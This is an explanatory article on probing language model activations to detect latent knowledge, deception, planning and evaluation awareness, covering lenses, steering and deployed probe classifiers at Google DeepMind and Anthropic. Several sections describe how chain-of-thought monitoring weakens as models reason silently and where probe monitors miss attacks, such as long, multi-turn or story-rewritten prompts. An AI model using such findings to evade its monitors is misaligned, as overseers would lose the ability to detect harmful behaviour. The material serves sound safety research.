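# Interactive probing of language models for latent knowledge, deception, planning and situational awareness

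## What is there to read inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, one piece at a time, what text should follow. In interactive probing, researchers read the numbers that the model computes between input and output, guess what some of them represent, change them, and check whether the output changes as expected. This is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the current interest in probing comes from safety concerns, because a model may hold information that its answers leave out, or behave well only when the input looks like a test, and the text it writes may not reveal either.

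### From words to numbers and back

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token gets a vector, here a list of several thousand numbers, and the vector passes up through a stack of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that Anthropic ran on its own Claude models, describes the vector at each position as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Researchers call it the residual stream. If h(ℓ) is the vector on arrival at layer ℓ, then

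h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + what layer ℓ computes.

The vector at the bottom of the stack encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the top, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. One pass from bottom to top is called a forward pass. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass. A component called attention also copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones.

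An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announces a method for turning activations into text, compares them to neural activity in the brain. In one respect, models are easier to study than brains. Whoever runs a model can record every number exactly and rerun the same input with a single number changed, but working out what the numbers mean is harder.

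### Concepts as directions

Most attempts start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an activation as a sum of concept vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. An activation therefore lies some distance along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), one activation might score high on "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid", "peak" and perhaps "Matterhorn". Researchers measure a concept's strength by projecting the activation onto that concept's direction.

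Projecting an activation onto one concept's direction can also pick up other concepts. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features to represent, and at most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be perpendicular to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, networks fit more features in by letting their directions overlap. Suppose an activation contains concept A with strength a and concept B with strength b, and their unit-length directions meet at an angle θ. Projecting onto A's direction gives a + b cos θ. If A is absent, b is 10 and cos θ is 0.2, the projection still gives 2.

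How much of a model works this way is an open question. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form of the hypothesis, on which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, on which nearly all are. Looking for a single property requires only that this property be one of the features that are approximately directions. Even then, directions can change from layer to layer or from language to language, as the same paper notes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that claims of this kind are well defined only for a particular model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. So "the model has a truth direction" is shorthand for something like "in this model, at this layer, on the last token of each sentence, this vector separates these true statements from these false ones."

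### Written reasoning and silent computation

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates each token of this text in a forward pass and takes it as input on the next, so it can use the text as scratch paper. The text does not record the computation inside each pass. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal processing, its scores on a set of school maths problems held up much better if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. The researchers take this to mean that writing out the steps puts into the text what the model would otherwise have to carry internally.

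A model's chain of thought is worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those with access only to actions, and that frontier models are generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several laboratories, recommended investing in such monitoring but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

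Written reasoning is most informative when the model cannot do without it. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports that models readily follow simple hints, even incorrect ones, but show their working in the chain of thought when a hint takes real computation to use. Its author had replicated this pattern across eleven models. The amount of work a model can do without writing it down is therefore a rough measure of what someone reading its reasoning might miss, and that amount has risen sharply. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested models on maths problems with no written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6 minutes, according to an account of the results in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming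 harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of this to ordinary progress. Models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing out their steps, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also reason better silently.

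Architecture may matter too. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covered reports that Astra departs from the design described above, in which the vector goes through each layer once per pass. In a model with recurrent depth, or looped transformer, the vector goes through some layers more than once per pass, so the model can do more computation without writing it out. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, examined whether this explains Astra's shorter chains of thought. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, Raschka thinks it does not; more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the computational depth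 of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On either explanation, the written reasoning contains less than it did, which is a reason to look at activations as well.

### Decodable, used, believed

Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, and it predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. This shows that the information can be decoded, meaning that the activations differ in a regular way between true and false statements. The probe alone doesn't show that the model knows or believes the statement is true, or that it uses this difference. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's output changes.

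Researchers can change an activation in three basic ways. Steering adds a direction v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes a direction v by subtracting h's projection onto v from h, and whatever depended on that direction should then fail. Researchers also ablate whole components by setting their output to zero. Patching replaces part of one activation with part of another. *Verbalizable Representations* often uses a variant in which the researcher measures how strongly two concepts are present, swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

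One experiment in that study shows that information can be decodable from a model's activations whatever the task, yet used only for some tasks. Sonnet 4.5 read short passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish, and then did one of several tasks. Using a lens, a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, the researchers found the name of the language at similar rates whatever the task. They then swapped Spanish for French inside the activations. Asked to name the language, the model now answered "French". Asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. The results held across eight passages.

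The continuation did depend on the language, since it came out in Spanish, so the model must have had that information in some other form that the swap did not change. A failed intervention is therefore evidence only against the model's use of one particular representation. Similarly, a model can use information that a reading fails to find. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with fixed line lengths, it broke the lines in about the right place although no number showed up in the lens. When it was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and it answered 46.

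Researchers are studying why some directions change a model's behaviour and others do not. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner link how strongly a feature steers behaviour to its connections with later parts of the network.

A model can use a piece of information without believing it. A model that reads a liar's testimony has to represent what the liar asserts, what the liar thinks and perhaps what the jury will conclude. It may use all of this to predict the next sentence, but none of it need be the model's own view, if it has one. The same problem arises with emotions. *Verbalizable Representations* cites work by Sofroniew and colleagues in which the same internal directions encoded an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a third person or the AI assistant. To attribute a belief to a model with any confidence, we would want a representation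 that guides its answers across many unrelated tasks, changes when the evidence changes, and stays the same when the model is playing a part. Some philosophers would require more. Experiments can settle whether information is decodable and often whether the model uses it, but whether it amounts to belief depends partly on how belief is defined.

### What researchers look for

Latent knowledge is information that a model holds and can use but does not state. Researchers have evidence of it when the model answers a direct question wrongly or not at all, but succeeds at other tasks that need the same information, and then fails at those tasks when its internal representation of the information is altered. A good probe score is not enough, because the probe may be detecting the wording of the prompts instead. The case for latent knowledge is weak if the model fails every task that needs the information,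 however researchers ask.

Deception is harder to establish because its definition has more parts. The model must give a false or misleading output despite having information to the contrary, and must do so in order to mislead. This excludes honest mistakes, where the model lacks the contrary information, and stories the user asked for, which mislead nobody. Evidence of deception would be contrary information active at the moment of the false output, together with a sign that the falsehood serves a purpose, such as its disappearing when misleading the listener would gain nothing. Suspicious words in a readout are weak evidence. In one audit that *Verbalizable Representations* describes, "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the readout while Claude Opus 4.5 was reading search results that really were fabricated. Those words are at least as consistent with the model recognizing someone else's deception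 as with it preparing its own.

To find planning, researchers look for a representation of a later output that forms early and shapes the steps leading to it. They test for this by changing the representation and checking whether the words before the goal change. When Anthropic's researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5's representation of the upcoming rhyme at the end of a verse, "coming fight" became "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. A change in the last word alone would have been much weaker evidence of planning. A probe's ability to predict the ending isn't evidence of planning either if the preceding text already makes that ending likely.

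Compositional structure means that the model builds a result out of parts. It may work out one fact and use it in the next step, or keep track of which thing fills which role. A plain sum of concept vectors cannot track roles. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same sum, so a model that tells them apart must also encode who bites whom. For multi-step answers, the evidence comes from replacing an intermediate result and seeing the final answer change to match. If the answer stays the same, the model may have memorised it or reached it by another route.

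Situational awareness is a model's information about itself and its circumstances, including whether it is being tested, trained or used normally. The part about tests is called evaluation awareness. An internal signal is evidence of evaluation awareness if it distinguishes tests from real use when the two look alike on the surface, and the evidence is stronger if removing the signal changes what the model does. It is evidence against this interpretation if the signal responds just as strongly to exam-style formatting or to any piece of fiction.

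### The loop

An investigation usually begins with a transcript in which something needs explaining. The researcher reads the activations at a few positions, forms a hypothesis, intervenes, compares the result with a control, and revises the hypothesis or picks new positions to read. *Verbalizable Representations* gives a small example of this process. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers hypothesized that the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the activations, the answer became 6.

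Because one prompt is weak evidence, the researchers repeated this kind of swap on 50 two-step prompts, picking replacements at random from the same category. The new answer ranked first in 70 percent of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Some of the failures may come from the tool, which has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary.

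The successes needed checking too, because the direction for "spider" might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would have inserted the new answer directly. So the researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Across the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the unspoken middle step took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model computes the middle step before the answer.

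Another control checks whether an intervention changes the output simply by damaging the model's computation. A large enough change to an activation in any direction will alter the output, so researchers often repeat the intervention with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector has the same effect, the result is no evidence that the chosen direction is special.

The loop needs access to the activations, so for a closed model like Claude the developer does most of the work. Outsiders can try the methods on open models, and Neuronpedia (2026), a public site for interpretability tools, offers several of them, including the lens. This lets outsiders check the tools independently, but not what Anthropic reports from inside Claude. Researchers elsewhere take those reports seriously. For example, the Google DeepMind talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* opened with Anthropic's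 work on evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, which the speaker said had influenced their view of how interpretability should proceed.

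## How does a researcher read a property that is known in advance?

When researchers know which property they want to detect, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, they can gather examples with and without it and train a probe on the model's activations to tell the two sets apart. A probe can be as simple as one direction in activation space and a cut-off. The hard parts are choosing the examples and judging whether a good test result will carry over to unfamiliar text.

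### Choosing the examples

The two sets should differ only in the property, as far as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for three behaviours on the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they gave the model the same unfinished reply, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after an instruction to be a deceptive one. The probe received activations only from the unfinished reply, which made up 7 of the 56 tokens. If it had also received activations from the instruction, it could have succeeded just by detecting the word "deceptive". The reply's activations can still differ, even though its words are identical, because attention carries information forward from the instruction.

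A probe for sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false claim, might learn to detect agreement of any kind. As a further safeguard, Bajwa and Poesio included replies that agreed with a true claim among the non-sycophantic examples. These replies made up 29 percent of that group, and a probe that detected any agreement would misclassify them.

The wording of the contrasting instructions can affect a probe's performance more than the layer, facts or tokens used to train it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B while varying all four. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the set of facts and 0.6 percent for the choice of tokens. When they repeated the experiment on the larger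 Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0 percent. The main experiment compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the low figure for layers doesn't show that any layer would work.

Probe accuracy can vary a good deal across a wider range of layers. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained a probe at every layer of Qwen3-30B to detect whether the prompt asked for an explanation suited to an expert or to a child. Accuracy rose from 0.64 at the first layer to 0.99 at layer 31. Researchers usually choose the layer by cross-validation. They train a probe at each layer on part of the data, test it on the rest and keep the layer whose probe does best.

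### Fitting a direction

The standard method is logistic regression. The probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the total into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which is −log p for each positive example and −log(1 − p) for each negative one. A positive example adds about 0.01 to the loss if p = 0.99 and 4.6 if p = 0.01, so confident mistakes add the most. Since an activation has thousands of numbers and the researcher may have only a few hundred examples, some weights will fit the training set by accident. Researchers limit this by adding a penalty for large weights.

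The alternative needs no training. The researcher averages the positive activations, averages the negative ones and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋.

A new activation's score is its dot product with v. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Marks and Tegmark, calls this a mass-mean probe. The probe can work with very little data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a usable direction from 16 pairs of prompts.

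A small example shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The positive examples are (2, 1) and (4, 5), and the negative ones are (0, 1) and (2, 5). The class means are (3, 3) and (1, 3), so v = (2, 0). The positives then score 4 and 8 and the negatives 0 and 4, which leaves one positive tied with one negative. This happens because the second number tracks something unrelated, say message length, and longer messages also have a higher first number.

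Logistic regression with little or no penalty on its weights moves towards the direction w = (2, −1), which subtracts the effect of length. With b = −1, both positives score 2 and both negatives score −2, giving probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A heavy penalty would turn w back towards the difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes more generally that logistic regression can separate the classes better when the class means are a poor guide to the boundary.

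### Steering with the same direction

Researchers can also use a probe's direction for steering. In the example, adding v to the negatives (0, 1) and (2, 5) gives (2, 1) and (4, 5), which are both real positive examples. With the logistic direction, adding (1.6, −0.8) is enough to raise both negatives' scores from −2 to 2, but it moves them to (1.6, 0.2) and (3.6, 4.2), which match no example in the data. This changes the number that tracks length, even though the message is as long as before. The probe gives these points the same score as real positives, but later layers may well respond to them differently.

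This is one reason the best direction for reading may be the wrong one for steering. *The Geometry of Truth* found the two kinds of probe about equally accurate, but the difference of means had more effect on whether models labelled statements true or false. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, reproduced some of these results on LLaMA-2-13B. The steering effects came within 0.03 of the originals, but some probe accuracies differed by up to 10.5 percentage points.

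The pattern doesn't hold for every behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio scaled each direction so that one unit covered the gap between the class averages, then compared the directions as detectors and as steering vectors. Logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, and the difference of means was better for steering them. For sycophancy the results were reversed, apparently in part because of the data. The best layer for steering could also be much earlier than the best layer for detection. These results come from one fairly small model, so they support testing both directions at several layers more than they support a rule about which to use.

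Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined the features that align with a truth probe's direction in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a few active features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features that were on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The probe's weights alone did not reveal which features influenced the answer, though the larger effect of the shared features is unsurprising because they were selected partly for that influence.

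Changing a probe's score does not show that steering has worked. *RAPTOR* (2026) chose the steering strength at each layer to push the probe's probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and almost always succeeded. The median strength ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across settings, though some cases needed as much as 249, and the paper evaluated the quality of the resulting text separately. Strong steering can break the model. For example, Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from Qwen3-32B at some combinations of layer and strength.

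A probe can sometimes read a property accurately even though steering along that property's direction barely changes the model's output. In experiments by Li and colleagues, steering Qwen3-30B along a direction for computational effort shortened its answers by 28 percent and raised its accuracy on maths problems from 81 to 88 percent. Steering along the direction for the audience's expertise had almost no effect, although the probe read that property nearly perfectly. Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the audience without using that information. This conclusion may be too strong, because they tried only one strength in each direction, and the probe may have detected the wording of the prompts, which named the audience outright.

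### From many tokens to one score

A probe gives a score for each token, but a monitor usually has to make one decision about a whole prompt or conversation. The simplest way to pool the scores is to average them, but this works badly when the relevant passage is short. If 20 tokens score 5 and the other 99,980 score −1, the average is −0.9988, almost the same as the −1 it would be without those 20 tokens. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but then one odd token can set off an alarm.

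One compromise is to use a moving average of the token scores. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues updated the average after each token, Eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5Eₜ₋₁, where sₜ is the probe's score for token t, and kept the highest value it reached. A few suspicious tokens in a row raise the average sharply, however long the surrounding text is. In their tests on Claude 3 Sonnet, this probe performed between two separate classifier models that used about 2 and 9 percent as much compute as the main model. A probe using the plain average did worse than the smallest classifier model they tried.

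An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It has a second vector q, gives each token a weight proportional to e^(q·h), and takes the weighted average of the token scores. Because the weights depend on the activations, the probe is no longer linear. Many versions also pass each activation through a small neural network first. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of pooling on Llama 3.3 70B. Attention performed best overall, but only slightly better than the plain average and an average weighted by the probe's own scores. Using only the last token did poorly throughout.

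### AUROC, thresholds and rare events

The researcher picks a threshold above which a score triggers an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of positive cases that score above it, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that score above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. In the two-number example, the difference of means gave the positives scores of 4 and 8 and the negatives scores of 0 and 4. Of the four positive-negative pairs, three are in the right order and one is tied, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. The logistic direction has an AUROC of 1.

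AUROC is useful for comparing probes because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it gives most of its weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of cases at a 1 percent false positive rate, and one transcript in 10,000 is a real case. In a million transcripts, the detector catches 95 of the 100 real cases and flags 1 percent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. So 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 percent, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 percent, roughly one in 10,500.

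Performance at such low rates can be much worse than the AUROC suggests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used probes to predict whether an AI agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output that it had just read. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5 percent of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Other monitors had thresholds meant to allow a 10 percent false alarm rate, but their actual rate on the test cases was between 18.7 and 20 percent. The test was small and used one 7-billion-parameter model. In two other settings, Gao found that activations improved detection at low false alarm rates.

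One difficulty is getting enough harmless cases to set the threshold. Suppose a researcher sets it at the highest score among n harmless cases. If more than 5 percent of all harmless cases scored above that level, the chance of drawing n cases with none above it would be below 0.95ⁿ. Getting that chance under 5 percent takes 59 independent cases. One of Gao's datasets had 23, so no finite threshold could meet the standard. With a false positive rate of 5 percent per check, the chance of at least one false positive over ten independent checks of the same task is 40.1 percent, so a monitor that checks an agent at every step needs a far stricter threshold than one that checks a single prompt.

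### Probes on live traffic

Companies accept these difficulties because probes add almost no computation. The model already computes the activations that a probe reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

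Probes are weaker detectors than the best language models, at least on unfamiliar data. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic prompts and tested it on other datasets, including real medical notes and conversations. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it detected 43 percent of high-stakes cases, while the best language model they tried detected 55 percent using up to a million times the compute. As few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probe noticeably.

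In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind give the most detailed public account of how probes cope with unfamiliar inputs. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. They trained the probes on middle-layer activations from about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. When choosing the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The long test prompts placed a request before, after or between whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

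| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, best short window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
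| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

On short prompts, the detectors perform fairly similarly. On long ones, the plain average misses nearly every attack, for the reason given above. The attention probe does little better, because 20 harmful tokens among 900,000 get only about 2 percent of the total weight even if each is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as an ordinary token. The moving average finds the attacks but flags too much harmless text, including three quarters of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

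The version that Kramár and colleagues selected computes the attention-weighted average inside every window of 10 tokens and uses the highest average. This reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88 to 3 percent without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times the resources. The activations evidently contained the information, but the earlier probes lost it when they pooled across tokens.

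The selected probe still had trouble with other unfamiliar inputs. It missed 26 percent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 percent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 14 and 21 percent of these attacks, respectively.

When training and test data come from the same source, the choice of probe matters less. On nine public datasets, Kramár and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.98 for attention probes and 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. The two scored the same on political news, but on commonsense moral judgements attention probes scored 0.94 and logistic regression 0.83. The attention probes also included a small neural network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage came from attention and how much from the extra layers.

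A probe takes little compute but makes too many mistakes to act on alone, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic both combine it with a language model. In the earlier example, suppose a second classifier dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 90 percent of the true ones. That leaves about 100 false alarms and 86 true ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are correct. This works only if the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8 percent of prompts on which the probe was least certain. They found that the combination had a lower error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

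Anthropic's system monitors conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and must score each reply while the model is still generating it. The training labels cover whole conversations, so a harmless opening is labelled "harmful" if the conversation later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards uncertain scores on every such opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave most of the weight in the loss to the positions with the highest harm scores. The probe could then rate the opening as harmless with little increase in the loss. On a fixed set of past attacks, it nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and its errors were more independent than a second classifier's. However, it also flagged more benign scientific requests.

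In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, which ended on 1 January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. It used 3.5 percent as much computation as the previous system. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model, down from 23.7 percent. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Those attempts tested the probe and the classifier together, so they do not show how well the probe alone would withstand attacks.

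## How does a researcher look for concepts nobody specified?

A probe can detect only the property its training examples illustrate. If a model is doing something nobody anticipated, researchers need a tool that suggests concepts instead of testing for one. Lenses do this by treating the model's vocabulary as a list of concepts and ranking its words for each activation. Sparse autoencoders learn a new list from the activations, and attribution graphs trace how the items on such a list affect one another.

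### The logit lens

In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist took the fixed matrix that turns a model's last activation into token scores and applied it to activations from earlier layers. Researchers call the scores logits, so the method got the name "logit lens":

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

Here norm rescales the activation, W_U is the output matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the next token the model would predict if the later layers added nothing.

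*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the method to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the lens gave vague continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens requires no training. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), researchers have used it and related lenses to show that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing another language, and that false worked examples in a prompt derail the model's predictions only after a certain layer.

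The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer. This is roughly true in the last few layers, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that earlier activations have not yet been rotated into the coordinates that the output matrix uses. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the output matrix scores "the" by the first number and "spider" by the second. In a middle layer, the model represents spiders with the first number, and later layers move that information to the second. The middle-layer activation (3, 0) represents a spider, but the logit lens gives "the" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises work by Belrose and colleagues showing that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

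Belrose and colleagues tried to fix this with the tuned lens, which uses a correction for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. This works well for predicting the output, but researchers often want to see what the model computes beforehand. On one two-step question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from well before the middle layers onwards and moved "Mars" lower in its ranking.

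### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They start from a small change δ to the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at position t and, through attention, at later positions t′. For small changes,

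change in h(L, t′) ≈ [∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ,

where L is the final layer. The term in brackets is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j gives the rise in the i-th number at the top per unit increase in the j-th number at layer ℓ. The J-lens uses the average of this matrix over many prompts, over all positions t, and over the present and later positions t′:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

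J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h)).

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the two-number example, suppose raising the first number by 1 in the middle layer raises the final numbers by 0.2 and 0.9 on average. The J-lens then turns (3, 0) into (0.6, 2.7), and "spider" scores higher than "the".

Each row of the matrix W_U J(ℓ) is a direction for one token. Applying the lens is therefore a bit like running a separate probe for every token in the vocabulary, but without labelled examples. Researchers can also steer with these directions, ablate them or swap one for another.

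The tuned lens and the J-lens both approximate the later layers with a simple map, but they behave very differently. Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review the study, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* offers an explanation. The tuned lens is fitted to predict the final layer, so when activations about one thing usually lead to conclusions about another, it outputs the conclusions. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures what a tiny increase in one concept would make the model more likely to say. An increase that small doesn't set off the further processing that leads to those conclusions.

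Including later positions also matters. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts at the token "Jordan", before it is clear which of them will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later in the text. Nanda notes that versions of the lens restricted to the present token did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

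### Why average over prompts?

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts helps to separate a concept from how the model uses it on one prompt. If a prompt asks for the capital of France, strengthening the representation of France makes "Paris" more likely, so the Jacobian for that prompt links France with Paris. On a prompt about wine or football, it would link France with other words. The link with the word "France" should recur more often and make up more of the average, because the model might go on to name the country in many contexts.

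The average need not resemble any of the individual Jacobians, as Ostrow and colleagues point out. They worked out which directions survive it. For a direction v of length 1,

length of J(ℓ)v = a × ρ₁ × ρ₂,

where a is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer, ρ₁ measures how steady the effect is from one token position to the next, and ρ₂ measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ₁ and ρ₂ lie between 0 and 1. A direction with a = 5, ρ₁ = 0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.1 scores 0.45. A weaker but more consistent direction with a = 2, ρ₁ = 0.9 and ρ₂ = 0.5 scores 0.9. On four open models, the J-lens directions were more consistent than random ones, as the theory predicts. The theory also implies a blind spot, because a concept may have large effects and still be faint in the lens if those effects vary a lot with context.

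Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, but in their own tests a J-lens fitted with only ten beat the logit and tuned lenses. Nanda considers ten almost as good as 1,000. Using fewer prompts saves a lot of computation because each prompt requires one backward pass, which calculates derivatives, for every number in the activation. A model with 6,144 numbers per activation would need about 61,000 backward passes for ten prompts and about 6.1 million for 1,000, although computers can run many of them at once. Nanda's team fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four prompts and eight high-end processors. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* is a published lens fitted with 250 prompts to an open model of about 950 billion parameters.

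### Reading the grid

Researchers display the readouts as a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each cell shows the top-ranked word. A researcher can follow one position through the layers to see how the model processes that token, or follow one layer across positions to see how long a concept persists. They can also pin a word to see its rank in every cell, which helps with words that are often near the top but rarely first. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* provides these displays for open models.

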